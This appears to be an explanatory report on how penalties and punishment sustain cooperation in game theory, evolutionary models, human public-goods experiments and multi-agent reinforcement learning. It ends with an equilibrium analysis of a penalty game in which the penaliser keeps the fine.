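The weak point is the threat used to make a victim pay to penalise its partner. If the victim once saved 0.3 by not paying, both players would have to earn 0 forever instead of 1. Neither could do better by changing only its own move, but both would gain if they agreed to ignore the lapse and start again. A victim that expects such an agreement has no reason to pay, so a partner that knows this won't fear the fine.

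Both ways of sustaining cooperation are cases of the folk theorem. *Foresighted policy gradient reinforcement learning* ('t Hoen, Bohte and La Poutré, 2008) explains that the theorem's proofs require agents to be able to observe at least some of what the others do, and to punish the deviations they observe at their own expense. It also points out that an agent's best response is never to punish if it considers only immediate payoffs.

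### Second-order free-riding

With two players, only the victim can impose the penalty. In a larger group, several members could do it, and each would prefer that another did.

In the four-player public goods game, each player has 20 tokens and a penalty costs 1 token for every 3 it removes. One player keeps his tokens and gains 12. Suppose that a fine of 15, which costs 5 to impose, would persuade him to contribute in the next round. His contribution would be worth 8 to each of the others, so a player who pays for the fine ends up 3 ahead, while one who lets somebody else pay ends up 8 ahead. Each would pay if nobody else were going to, so the choice resembles Chicken. If the fine cost 10 to impose, no single player would gain by paying for it, although the three contributors together would gain 24 from his contribution.

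Second-order free-riding is cooperating while leaving others to pay for penalising defectors. In *Why People Punish Defectors*, Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe punishment as a public good that cooperators who don't punish can exploit.

A group that plays repeatedly can assign the job of punishing. In one version of the model by 't Hoen and colleagues, the agents form a ring and each can penalise only the next one along, so it is clear who should have acted. In the public goods game with $R = 32$, $T = 44$ and $P = 20$, a fine of 12 costs the assigned punisher 4. Under the repeated-game conditions, imposing it is worthwhile if the discount factor is at least 4/16, or 0.25. Without penalties, the threat of permanent defection sustains cooperation only if the discount factor is at least 0.5. Assigning punishers this way is fragile, though, because everyone has to know whose turn it was to punish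 and whether they did, and the whole group has to stop contributing if one member keeps the 4 tokens instead of imposing the fine.

Evolutionary models don't require this kind of foresight. Each agent follows a fixed strategy, and strategies that earn more spread, either because their users have more offspring or because others imitate them. Cooperators who never punish earn more than punishers whenever there is a defector to punish, but the difference shrinks as defectors become rare, since punishers then have less punishing to do. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, argue from this that competition between groups can preserve punishment, because groups with many punishers cooperate more, and punishers in those groups earn only slightly less than cooperators who don't punish.

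If cooperators occasionally defect by mistake, punishers keep paying to penalise them and so earn less than cooperators who don't punish. Non-punishers then slowly replace punishers, and eventually defectors can return. Punishers also have trouble spreading when they are rare, because a lone punisher among defectors has to pay to penalise everyone. The main evolutionary models address one or both of these problems.

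### Penalising those who don't penalise

The obvious way to stop second-order free-riding is to penalise it too. In *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, Boyd and Richerson (1992) modelled groups whose members repeatedly choose whether to cooperate and then whom to punish. They found that punishers can spread from small numbers if one member gains at least as much from the group's cooperation as it loses by coercing everybody else. Henrich and Boyd explain that such punishers never become more than modestly common, because others do better by leaving the punishing to them.

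Boyd and Richerson got a stronger result from strategies they called moralistic. A moralist cooperates, punishes defectors and also punishes anyone who fails to punish. Where moralists are common, an agent that avoids punishing others to protect its own payoff is punished like a defector. If the punishment is severe enough, no rare alternative strategy can spread.

The main objection is in the title, in the words "or anything else". An agent in a population of moralists weighs complying against being punished, regardless of whether the required behaviour benefits anyone. Moralists could enforce a rule that every farmer must burn a tenth of the harvest, and a farmer who refused, or who let a neighbour refuse, would be worse off. The model therefore explains how punishment can keep a norm in place, but not why the norm should be cooperation. A few moralists in a population of defectors would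 also face ruinous fees for punishing them.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod had used the same idea in a simulation in 1986. He used the term *metanorm* for a norm that requires people to enforce another norm. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt his program and described how it works in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*. It has 20 agents, and when one defects, it gains 3 points and each of the others loses 1. Each opportunity to defect comes with a random probability that any given agent will see it, and an agent defects if that probability is below its "boldness". A witness punishes with a probability equal to its "vengefulness", which takes 9 points from the defector and 2 from the witness. After every four rounds, the more successful agents reproduce and the least successful die out, with occasional mutations.

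When agents can punish only defectors, vengeful agents lower their own payoff by punishing, so vengefulness declines and defection takes over. Axelrod then added a metanorm, which let agents also punish anyone who saw a defection and did not punish it, again losing 2 to take away 9. In five runs of 100 generations each, the agents ended up punishing defection and rarely defecting.

Galan and Izquierdo ran the program 1,000 times for a million generations. After 100 generations the norm was almost always in place, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed. This is partly because the norm makes agents timid, so they defect only when they are very unlikely to be seen, and a witness who ignores such a defection is just as unlikely to be seen. In a simplified version of the model where everyone is fully vengeful, boldness settles at 4/169, or about 2.4%. At that level, a witness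 who ignores a defection can expect to lose about 2.6 in penalties, barely more than the 2 it saves by not penalising the defector. If boldness drops a little further, ignoring defections becomes the better choice, vengefulness declines, and bolder agents eventually take over.

Strangely, when Galan and Izquierdo raised the reward for defecting from 3 to 10, the norm survived in almost all runs. Boldness settled at a higher level, agents defected more openly, and witnesses who did nothing could expect to lose about 7.

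Axelrod's payoffs were also extreme. In one round an agent could gain 3 by defecting but lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. When Galan and Izquierdo divided the metanorm's fee and fine by ten, which they considered more realistic, the norm collapsed quickly. Other ways of choosing which agents reproduce also made collapse more likely.

Metanorms lead to a regress. Punishing a passive witness also lowers the punisher's own payoff, so agents have a reason to leave it to others, and someone would then have to punish the agents who did. The problem doesn't show up in Axelrod's program because it uses a single number for vengefulness at both levels, so an agent can't punish defectors while sparing passive witnesses. Galan and Izquierdo doubt that the norm could last without this link. Moralists deal with the regress by treating a failure to punish at any level as an offence, which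 requires them to keep track of who was supposed to punish whom.

Henrich and Boyd offer a different solution. Agents need to punish non-punishers less often than defectors, and they need punishment at each further level even less often. At some level, an agent gains so little by not punishing that a weak tendency to copy the majority outweighs the gain. Punishment at that level then supports punishment at the level below, and so on down to cooperation. This works only if agents copy the majority and punishment is already common.

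### Reputation

Second-order free-riding would disappear if penalising others left an agent better off. Panchanathan and Boyd (2004), in *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem*, describe one such penalty, refusing to help. Their agents first decide whether to contribute to a group project, then play many rounds of mutual aid. In each round, one member of the group needs help and the others can give it. "Shunners" contribute to the project and help everyone except members with a bad reputation. An agent that fails to contribute gets a permanently bad reputation. An agent that refuses to help somebody with a good reputation gets a bad reputation temporarily. Refusing to help somebody with a bad reputation does not damage an agent's reputation.

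A shunner therefore penalises a free-rider by keeping the cost of the help it would otherwise have given. In effect, the fee is negative. Let $n$ be the size of the group, $w$ the probability of another round, $e$ the probability of failing to help by mistake, $b$ the value of help to the recipient, $h$ its cost to the helper and $x$ the cost of contributing to the project. Defectors can't spread among shunners if

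$$\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{1-e}{1-w}\,(b-h)(1-we) \;>\; x.$$

The left-hand side is roughly the value of belonging to the mutual aid system. In one of Panchanathan and Boyd's examples, the group has 100 members, help costs 1 and is worth 2, there are 20 rounds on average, and members fail to help by mistake 5% of the time. Belonging is then worth about 17.9, while contributing costs 5.

Mistakes strengthen this kind of punishment. A member that fails to help by mistake loses its good reputation for a while. Shunners then keep the resources they would have used to help it, so they do better than the would-be second-order free-riders, who cooperate with everybody and give those resources up.

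The condition doesn't depend on the project's value to the group, so shunning can stabilise wasteful projects too, as moralistic punishment can. Shunning also requires everyone to know how everyone else has behaved, and it is hard to establish. If most agents already practise mutual aid but ignore who contributed to the project, they see a shunner refuse help to people they consider respectable. They then stop helping the shunner, who loses more the longer mutual aid lasts.

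In *Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, Fowler (2005) objected that Panchanathan and Boyd had left out agents who contribute to the project and then defect during mutual aid. In his simplified version of the model, cooperation breaks down once such agents appear. But under the original rules, an agent who refuses to help respectable members loses its good reputation, so shunners should refuse to help it. The objection seems most serious where reputations don't reliably reflect who helped whom.

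Reputation could also reward agents that pay for ordinary penalties. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) suggest that punishing a defector can show others that an agent is a good partner, and that the better partners it gains may be worth more to it than the fee.

### Optional participation

Neither moralists nor shunners can easily spread when they are rare. Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues found in *Via Freedom to Coercion* (2007) that punishers can spread from rarity if agents are free to stay out of the common project.

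In one model, five agents at a time are drawn from a population of 100 and invited to play a public goods game. Contributing costs 1, and the contributions are tripled and divided among the participants. Punishers contribute and then pay 0.3 to fine each defector 1. Cooperators contribute but don't punish. Non-participants receive a safe income of 1.

A single punisher in a group with four defectors contributes 1, gets 0.6 back and pays 1.2 in fees, for a payoff of −1.6. But defectors with nobody to exploit earn 0, less than the safe income, so agents start to stay out. Once most agents stay out, the few who take part are in small groups. In a group of two, each unit an agent contributes returns 1.5 to that agent, so the dilemma disappears. Two punishers in such a group earn 2 each and have no one to punish. Punishers can therefore spread while punishing is cheap, and by the time groups are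 large again, there are enough of them to deter defection.

| Share of time the population spends as each type | Punishers | Cooperators | Non-participants | Defectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation optional | 72% | 14% | 9% | 5% |
| Participation compulsory | 0% | 0% | n/a | 100% |
| Optional, but nobody can punish | n/a | 39% | 48% | 13% |
| Optional, and punishers also fine non-participants | 40% | 24% | 28% | 8% |

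These figures assume that new strategies appear very rarely. Cooperators eventually replace punishers by chance, because the two earn exactly the same when there are no defectors. Defectors then return and the cycle begins again. Adding fines for cooperators who didn't punish made little difference, since punishers, cooperators and defectors were rarely all present at once.

The main objection is that people can't opt out of many dilemmas. Hauert and colleagues themselves mention the climate, which affects everyone whether or not they help protect it. The explanation also requires that agents do better by staying out than by joining a group of defectors, and that two contributors can achieve something useful without the rest. That may be possible in hunting, but not in building a flood wall.

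### Coordinated punishment

Punishers could also avoid ruinous losses by waiting until there are enough of them. In the model that Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) present in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, agents can first signal, at a small loss to themselves, that they are willing to punish. They go ahead only if the number of signals reaches a quorum, as Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* explains. A willing punisher in a group of defectors therefore loses only the small amount it gave up to signal.

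The model also assumes that punishing a defector costs less in total when more agents join in. For example, a sheriff who confronts a gang alone will probably die, while one with a posse faces less risk and is more likely to succeed. If the total cost were inversely proportional to the number of punishers, each of ten punishers would bear a hundredth of a lone punisher's cost. Under these assumptions, punishers can spread from small numbers and raise the average payoff of their groups.

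However, a signal that takes little effort to send is easy to fake. An agent could signal, help reach the quorum and then leave the others to face the defector. The punishers would need to notice this and penalise it, which brings back the problem of metanorms. Rare punishers must also meet often enough to reach the quorum, so either the quorum has to be small or similar agents have to end up in the same groups.

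Agents can make punishment depend on local conditions without signalling. In *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games*, Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2025) simulated agents on a grid, each belonging to five overlapping groups. Some punishers doubled both the fee and the fine, but only in groups where at least half the members contributed. They eliminated defectors at fines 10–20% lower than those needed by punishers who doubled them where defectors were in the majority. By concentrating on mostly cooperative groups, they avoided wasting fees deep inside areas dominated by defectors. When contributions were multiplied by only 2.5, though, neither approach could prevent defection once the basic fee rose above about 0.7.

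### Paying in advance

With pool punishment, members have already paid the fee for punishment by the time anyone defects. A member who sees a defection can't save the fee by declining to punish, so the backward induction that makes individual threats non-credible doesn't apply to that member.

In *Social Learning Promotes Institutions for Governing the Commons* (2010), Karl Sigmund and colleagues compared peer punishment with pool punishment, in which agents pay into a fund that penalises others. Their model also let agents stay out of the common project. Peer punishers did better when the fund penalised only those who failed to contribute to the project. Supporters of the fund pay in every round, so cooperators who don't support it have a constant advantage over those who do.

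The result reversed when the fund also penalised members who hadn't paid into it. Peer punishers can't recognise a second-order free-rider while everyone is cooperating, because there are no defectors to punish, but a missing payment to the fund is visible in every round. Pool punishers could therefore stop non-payers from spreading, and pool punishment lasted longer than peer punishment.

This stability requires a group to keep funding penalties even when its members behave well and none are used. The members also have to agree on who will hold the fund and impose the fines. Dasgupta and Musolesi point out that agents in a distributed system, such as a peer-to-peer network, may not be able to agree on a central punisher they all trust.

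## Do penalties make groups of people better off?

Penalties can make people cooperate more and still leave them poorer, because every fee and fine takes money out of the group. In the four-player public goods game, a player who contributes his 20 tokens instead of keeping them adds 12 to the group's total earnings. Suppose he keeps them and the others fine him 12 tokens, paying 1 token for every 3 they remove. The fine and the 4 tokens in fees reduce the group's earnings by 16, so the group gains only if the fine leads him to contribute in at least two rounds when he otherwise wouldn't have. Researchers therefore need to measure earnings after fees and fines as well as cooperation.

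### The first experiments

In 1992, Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner let players penalize each other in a game about a common-pool resource, such as a fishery, where each user gains by taking more than is good for the group. *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments* (Nikiforakis and Normann, 2005) describes how players could pay for points that reduced another member's income. Penalties significantly increased cooperation, but *Winners Don't Punish* (Dreber, Rand and colleagues) lists the experiment among those in which penalties reduced the average payoff.

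Fehr and Gächter's public goods experiment compared "partners", who stayed in the same group, with "strangers", whose groups changed every round. Players penalised free-riders heavily, and the penalties grew the further a free-rider's contribution fell below the group's standard. Players generally penalise more when groups stay the same, and contributions also rise more. In Fehr and Gächter's second experiment, published in 2002, each token spent on penalties removed the same amount from the penalised player. Penalties again increased contributions, and Dreber and colleagues again list the average payoff as lower with penalties.

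The losses tended to shrink as these experiments went on. According to Engelmann and Nikiforakis, earnings in groups with penalties were often lower overall but rose over time, as more people cooperated and there was less to penalise.

### Penalising strangers

People don't penalise others only to earn more later, because they do it even in the last round, when there are no later earnings to gain. They also penalise strangers, whose later contributions mostly benefit somebody else.

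In *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation*, Fudenberg and Pathak delayed the information about who had lost what, and penalties and payoffs both rose slightly. Two explanations for why people penalize others predict fewer penalties in this case, because a penalty can't teach anyone a lesson until people can see it. The first is the selfish explanation that a penalty might set off a wave of punishment that eventually benefits the person who started it. The second is that people apply habits from everyday life, where they usually meet the same people again.

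Some people evidently punish for reasons other than future income. Their presence can make a threat of punishment credible even when backward induction implies it shouldn't be. They may also keep paying to punish after the group has stopped gaining from it.

### Penalties in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Dreber and colleagues asked whether penalties help when two people meet repeatedly and can already answer defection with defection. They had 104 students play in anonymous pairs. After each round there was a 75% chance of another, and when a game ended the students got new partners.

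Cooperating meant paying 1 to give the partner 2, or 3 in another version. Defecting meant taking 1 from the partner. Some students could also pay 1 to make the partner lose 4. In the version where cooperation gave the partner 3, a player's payoffs were:

| Player's move | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner penalises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −2 | −5 |
| Defect | 4 | 0 | −3 |
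| Penalise | 2 | −2 | −5 |

Players here could penalise only in place of cooperating or defecting, not afterwards, so a player who answered a defection with a penalty earned 2 less in that round than one who answered by defecting.

| | Benefit of 2, no penalties | Benefit of 2, penalties | Benefit of 3, no penalties | Benefit of 3, penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices to cooperate | 21.2% | 52.4% | 43.0% | 59.7% |
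| Choices to penalise | n/a | 7.6% | n/a | 5.8% |
| Implied average payoff per round | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Dreber and colleagues found no significant difference in average payoff between games with and without penalties. The frequencies, which also give the payoffs in the last row, show why. When the benefit is 2, each act of cooperation adds 1 to the pair's total, defection only moves 1 from one player to the other, and each penalty reduces the total by 5. One penalty therefore cancels out the gain from five acts of cooperation. Cooperation more than doubled when penalties were available, but the penalties offset the gain.

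The people who penalised most tended to earn least. When the benefit was 2, none of the five highest earners ever used a penalty. To check whether high earners had just been lucky to meet cooperative partners, Dreber and colleagues looked at how people responded when a partner defected. High earners usually defected in return, while low earners were more likely to penalise.

This is good evidence that penalising was a poor way to make money in this game, but weaker evidence that the high earners gained nothing from penalties. They may have been second-order free-riders, whose partners cooperated partly because other people had penalised them or might do so.

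### Longer games

Gächter, Renner and Sefton replied in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008) that the earlier experiments were too short. Groups pay for most penalties near the start but benefit from cooperation in every later round. For example, a group that destroys 60 tokens in early penalties and then earns 6 extra tokens per round needs ten rounds to break even, and the earlier experiments often lasted no longer than that.

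Researchers recruited 207 people for a public goods game in groups of three and extended the game to 50 rounds, according to Discover's *Why punishment is worth it in the end*. Over that length, groups with penalties earned much more than groups without them. Bryner, in *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*, attributes the difference to higher contributions and fewer fines. Gächter told her that free-riders knew there were punishers in the group, so the threat was usually enough.

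Earnings fell in the fiftieth and final round. National Geographic's edition of the Discover article describes players either trying their luck or punishing "with impunity". Gächter argues that real relationships rarely have such a definite end. The penalties in that round are still further evidence against a purely selfish explanation of punishment.

Two features of the game may limit this result. Engelmann and Nikiforakis point out that players could penalise each other only once per round and anonymously, which made counter-penalties difficult. Players also received fresh tokens each round. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) imagine a band of hunters in which a punished man and his punisher are both weaker the next day, so the band catches less and everyone grows weaker still. If losses accumulate like this, heavy punishment at the start could cancel the benefit of a longer game.

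A long game can also help a group enforce a harmful rule. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* reports on four-player groups that played a version of Gächter and colleagues' game in which contributing lowered the group's earnings, even before subtracting fees and fines.

### The ratio of fine to fee

Nikiforakis and Normann tested whether the outcome depends on how much the target loses for each token the penaliser spends. They used the four-player public goods game with 20 tokens and ten rounds, and kept each group together throughout. Each penalty point cost the penaliser 1 token and took 1, 2, 3 or 4 tokens from the target, depending on the treatment. A fifth treatment had no penalties. Six groups played each version, 120 people in all.

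| Tokens removed per token of fee | Contributions after the first round | When total earnings overtook those of groups without penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | fell | never |
| 2 | roughly constant | last two rounds |
| 3 | rose | round 7 |
| 4 | rose | round 4 |

In the last two rounds, members of groups without penalties contributed nothing in 79% of their choices and everything in 2%. In groups with penalties at a ratio of 4, the figures were 6% and 75%. Penalties reduced earnings at the start in every treatment, and they significantly raised earnings over the whole game only at ratios of 3 and 4.

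A higher ratio of fine to fee makes a given fine cheaper to impose. Removing the 12 tokens that a player gains by free-riding takes 12 tokens in fees at a ratio of 1 but only 3 at a ratio of 4. Counting both the fine and the fees, the group loses 24 tokens at a ratio of 1 and 15 at a ratio of 4.

The ratio also matters to people who dislike unequal incomes, as in a model by Fehr and Schmidt that Nikiforakis and Normann discuss. At a ratio of 1, the penaliser loses as much as the free-rider, so the gap between their incomes stays the same. At a ratio of 3, each token the penaliser spends narrows the gap by 2, which gives someone who wants a fairer outcome a reason to penalise.

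Backward induction predicts that the ratio makes no difference to selfish players, which is hard to reconcile with the large differences between treatments.

### 360 versions of the game

Each of these experiments varied only one or two features of a game, so it is hard to tell whether their results differ because of penalties or because of some other feature. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) varied 14 features at once. *Science* published the journal version, *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games*, in April 2026, with the same headline range of effects.

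Alsobay and colleagues ran an experiment with 7,100 people and 360 conditions. Groups had 2 to 20 members and played for up to 30 rounds. Some could talk in a chat window, and some could reward one another. The fine was between one and four times the fee. To estimate the effect of penalties in each setting, the researchers paired games that had identical rules, except that only one game in each pair allowed penalties.

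The researchers collected the data in two waves. The first covered 320 conditions and ran each once, which gave broad but imprecise results. The second covered 40 new conditions, or 20 pairs, with 8 to 12 games in each. The researchers chose the new conditions at random and registered the choice before collecting the data, so the second wave could test patterns they found in the first.

To compare earnings across games with different stakes, they used normalised efficiency:

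$$\frac{E_{\text{group}} - E_{\text{nobody contributes}}}{E_{\text{everybody contributes}} - E_{\text{nobody contributes}}}$$

where each $E$ is a group's total earnings. The four-player game from earlier yields 80 tokens a round if nobody contributes and 128 if everybody does, so a group that earns 104 scores 0.5. A score can fall below zero if penalties destroy enough, and rewards can push it above 1.

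| | Wave 1, no penalties | Wave 1, penalties | Wave 2, no penalties | Wave 2, penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | 73% | 80% | 74% | 82% |
| Normalised efficiency | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

People contributed more in both waves when penalties were available, but their groups earned less on average. The drop in earnings was smaller in the second wave, where the 95% confidence interval just includes zero (−0.087 to 0.001).

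A few penalties are enough to produce a loss like this. In the four-player game, raising contributions from 73% to 80% adds about 3.4 tokens a round to the group's earnings. If each token spent on fees takes 3 tokens from the target, the group is worse off once its members' fees total more than about 0.84 tokens a round.

The effect of penalties varied widely between settings, which the averages don't show. Since Alsobay and colleagues ran each first-wave condition only once, they grouped similar settings into 20 clusters. Penalties raised efficiency from 0.56 to 0.80 in the best cluster, a gain of 43%, and reduced it from 0.78 to 0.44 in the worst, a loss of 44%. In the second wave, the effects ranged from a 29% gain (0.63 to 0.81) to a 44% loss (0.72 to 0.40).

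The extremes probably overstate how much the true effects vary, because the best and worst of 20 noisy estimates partly reflect luck. The estimated loss in the worst first-wave cluster was 0.34, with a standard error of 0.22, so the true loss could plausibly be zero. Alsobay and colleagues estimate that real differences between settings account for only 34% to 37% of the variation in the estimates. Even so, tests in both waves suggested that the estimates varied more than they would by chance. Penalties reduced efficiency in 15 of the 20 first-wave clusters.

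### When penalties help

Alsobay and colleagues trained a statistical model on the first wave to predict how efficient groups with penalties would be. The model's inputs for each new setting were the rules and the efficiency of the matching groups without penalties. It explained 53% of the variation in the second wave, compared with 2% for the average forecast of 53 academics and 5% for that of 500 laypeople. No individual forecaster beat it, although the best layperson came extremely close.

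To find out which features the model relied on, they shuffled the values of one feature at a time and measured how much the model's prediction error grew.

| Feature shuffled | Increase in prediction error |
|---|---|
| Communication | 60% |
| Whether tokens start in the common pot or in private accounts | 18% |
| Number of rounds | 11.5% |
| Availability of rewards | 4.6% |
| Ratio of fine to fee | close to zero |

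Communication was the most important feature in all five models that Alsobay and colleagues tried, and its predicted effect was consistently positive. They suggest that talking lets people agree on what they expect of one another and decide whom to penalise, so people waste less on arbitrary or excessive fines.

But the 60% figure measures how useful communication was for prediction, not how much it improves the effect of penalties. People who can talk may cooperate more whether or not they can penalise. The model could account for this using the efficiency of groups without penalties, but in the first wave that efficiency usually came from a single game. Some of the apparent importance of communication may therefore come from its general effect on cooperation.

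Groups can also avoid the need for penalties by communicating. In one first-wave game, 15 players agreed in the chat to spend all their coins on rewarding one another. They earned so much more than any other group that Alsobay and colleagues excluded the game as an outlier.

Longer games made penalties more effective only when people could communicate, and the benefit was smaller if they could see what everyone else had earned. Alsobay and colleagues suggest this may be because people lose interest in enforcing cooperation when they see free-riders or non-punishers earning more than they do, or because they hesitate to fine somebody who could identify them and retaliate.

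This finding limits how far we can generalise from the 50-round experiment, but it doesn't overturn that experiment's result. The longest games here had only 30 rounds, and group size and many other rules also varied. Nikiforakis and Normann's players couldn't communicate, but their earnings still improved over time relative to groups without penalties.

The effect of the starting position was more surprising. If tokens started in the common pot and people could withdraw any amount, penalties worked better than when tokens started in private accounts. If people had to withdraw everything or nothing, penalties worked worse. The amounts at stake were the same in both cases, and the experiment doesn't explain the reversal.

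### Does the ratio matter after all?

Alsobay and colleagues' finding on the ratio of fine to fee appears to contradict Nikiforakis and Normann, who found large differences between ratios of 1 and 4. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that the context may matter more than the design of the penalty, or that the model may have picked up accidental patterns in the first wave that hid a real effect.

The second explanation is plausible. The model learned from only 150 usable pairs of single games. It was a linear regression that shrinks weak effects towards zero, and although it allowed features to interact in pairs, it might have missed a threshold like the one Nikiforakis and Normann found between ratios of 2 and 3. Testing it on just 20 new settings also left little chance of detecting a modest effect. Alsobay and colleagues later describe the effects of punishment cost and impact as negligible,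 which goes further than this evidence allows.

The two results could also both be right. By the end of Nikiforakis and Normann's games, most people in groups without penalties were contributing nothing, so a stronger deterrent could make a large difference. In the larger experiment, people contributed 73% of their tokens without penalties, which left less room for improvement, so the extra damage from each fine could easily offset the benefit of the extra deterrence.

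Nikiforakis and Normann provide the better evidence about the ratio's effect, because they changed it while keeping everything else the same. But they tested only one game, with six groups per ratio and no communication. A high ratio probably helps groups that can't talk and would otherwise stop cooperating, but in other groups it is a poor predictor of whether penalties will leave the group better off.

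Applying results from any of these games to everyday life is a larger step still. Almaatouq, one of Alsobay's co-authors, says in MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026) that there is "a large gap" between such games and problems like vaccination or recycling. He recommends that policymakers run similar experiments in the setting they care about.

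## What happens if the penaliser keeps the fine?

An agent that keeps the fines it imposes has no reason to leave the penalising to others. Schmid and colleagues built their fee-free penalties on this idea. They wanted one mechanism that would make defection less tempting and reward agents for penalising, so that none would become second-order free-riders.

Letting the penaliser keep the fine gives every agent a reason to penalise, but it rewards them as much for penalising cooperators as for penalising defectors. Similarly, a parking attendant who keeps the money from every ticket has a reason to write many tickets, but earns as much from ticketing a legally parked car as an illegally parked one.

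### The penalty game

Schmid and colleagues start from an ordinary game, in which each agent $i$ has a set of moves and a payoff $r_i$ that depends on everyone's moves. They add a set of penalty actions for each agent and a single penalty value $p$, which they write as a negative number, so $p = -2$ means a fine of $f = 2$.

Each of an agent's six combined actions is a pair $(e_i, x_i)$, with $e_i$ for its own move and $x_i$ for the move it wants to penalise:

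| | Name cooperation | Name defection | Name nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | CC | CD | C– |
| Defect | DC | DD | D– |

The first letter is the agent's own move and the second is the move it names. When agents $i$ and $j$ meet, $i$ receives

$$r_i' = r_i + f\,[x_i = e_j] - f\,[x_j = e_i],$$

where each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose A cooperates and names defection, while B defects and names nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they would get −0.5 and 1.5 without penalties. A fine of 2 reverses that, leaving A with 1.5 and B with −0.5, while the pair's total stays at 1.

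In a larger group, agents could choose a penalty setting for every other member, but the number of combined actions would grow exponentially with group size. Each agent would have 54 to choose from in a group of four, and about $2 \times 10^{30}$ in a group of 64. Schmid and colleagues avoid this by matching agents into random pairs each round and letting them penalise only their current partner, which keeps the number at six.

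### Results with two players

In the two-player games, each agent keeps six estimates, one per combined action, and has no record of what its partner did in the last round, so it can't learn a strategy that responds to its partner's behaviour, such as win-stay, lose-shift.

Schmid and colleagues ran each game 100 times for 4,000 rounds, with and without penalties. In the Prisoner's Dilemma without penalties, some pairs settled into mutual defection. With a fine of 2, the pairs consistently cooperated after about 500 rounds and earned the highest possible total.

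Accounts of the other two games conflict. According to the paper, without penalties agents in Stag Hunt did almost as well as possible, while penalties raised the results in Chicken to nearly optimal. Schmid (2023) covers the same experiments in a doctoral dissertation, *Dezentrale Marktmechanismen zur Förderung kooperativen Verhaltens in selbstinteressierten Multiagentensystemen*, but reports that penalties changed little in Chicken and led agents in Stag Hunt to cooperate every time. One account may have the labels of these two games swapped. In both accounts, penalties helped most in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

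The fine of 2 came from a search that Schmid describes in the dissertation. It covered 150 penalty values in the Prisoner's Dilemma, from a fine of 5 to a reward of 10. Fines of 1.8 or more almost always produced optimal results. Below 1.8, results dropped sharply, and similar values often produced very different amounts of cooperation. When agents could reward each other instead, some values increased cooperation and others led to little or none.

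### What selfish players would do in a single round

The success of these learners is surprising because a single round of the penalty game has no equilibrium in which both players cooperate. Schmid and colleagues don't derive the equilibria, so the calculation below is this report's own, using only their payoff rule.

A player loses nothing by naming a move and may collect the fine, so naming a move is never worse than naming none. Schmid and colleagues are therefore right that using penalties is a dominant strategy, and the mechanism removes second-order free-riding. But the players still have to decide which move to name. Each wants to name the move its partner is about to make and to avoid the move its partner has named.

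With a fine of 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leads the players in a circle:

| Partner's choice | Payoff from copying the partner | Best reply | Payoff from best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect, name defection | 0 | Cooperate, name defection | 1.5 |
| Cooperate, name defection | 1 | Cooperate, name cooperation | 3 |
| Cooperate, name cooperation | 1 | Defect, name cooperation | 3.5 |
| Defect, name cooperation | 0 | Defect, name defection | 2 |

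The second row matters most. Both players cooperate and name defection as the action to penalise, as the designers hoped. With a costly penalty, this can be an equilibrium. When the penaliser keeps the fine, however, either player can triple its payoff by naming cooperation instead, because its partner is certain to cooperate. The partner then has a reason to defect.

In a pure equilibrium, each player knows the other's move and names it, so both pay a fine and both collect one, and the fines cancel. A player who switches moves avoids its own fine but still collects its partner's, so it gains unless switching lowers its payoff in the underlying game by at least $f$. The most a player can lose by abandoning the equilibrium move is 0.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 1 in Chicken and Stag Hunt. A fine of 2 is larger than either loss, so none of the three games has a pure equilibrium.

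Both players must therefore randomise. Let $q$ be the probability that a player cooperates and $y$ the probability that it names cooperation. The partner earns $qf$ on average by naming cooperation and $(1-q)f$ by naming defection. If naming one move earned more, the partner would always name it, and with a fine of 2 the player would then do better never to make that move. The two payoffs must be equal, so $q = \tfrac{1}{2}$.

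A player will only mix its own moves if cooperating and defecting pay the same. Against a partner who cooperates half the time, that requires

$$\frac{R+S}{2} - yf = \frac{T+P}{2} - (1-y)f,$$

which gives

$$y = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{(T-R)+(P-S)}{4f}.$$

The numerator is the sum of greed and fear. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this sum is 1, so with a fine of 2 the players name cooperation with probability 0.375 and defection with probability 0.625. In the other two games greed and fear cancel out, so the players name each move half the time.

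| Fine of 2 | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of cooperating | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of naming cooperation | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average payoff | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Equilibrium payoffs without penalties | 0 each | 1 and 4, or 2 each if both randomise | 4 each or 1 each |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, raising the fine above 0.5 doesn't increase cooperation. It changes only what the players name and how much money changes hands. With a fine of 20, the players still cooperate half the time, and the probability of naming cooperation rises to 0.4875. If they cooperated more often than that, naming cooperation would be more profitable than naming defection, and the larger fine would fall on cooperators.

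The mechanism partly helps selfish players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they would otherwise earn nothing, but it harms them in Stag Hunt. With a fine of 2, a player who expects its partner to cooperate and name cooperation gets 4 by doing the same, since the fines cancel, but 5 by defecting. Mutual cooperation is therefore no longer an equilibrium, and the players average 2 instead of 4.

### Why did the learners cooperate?

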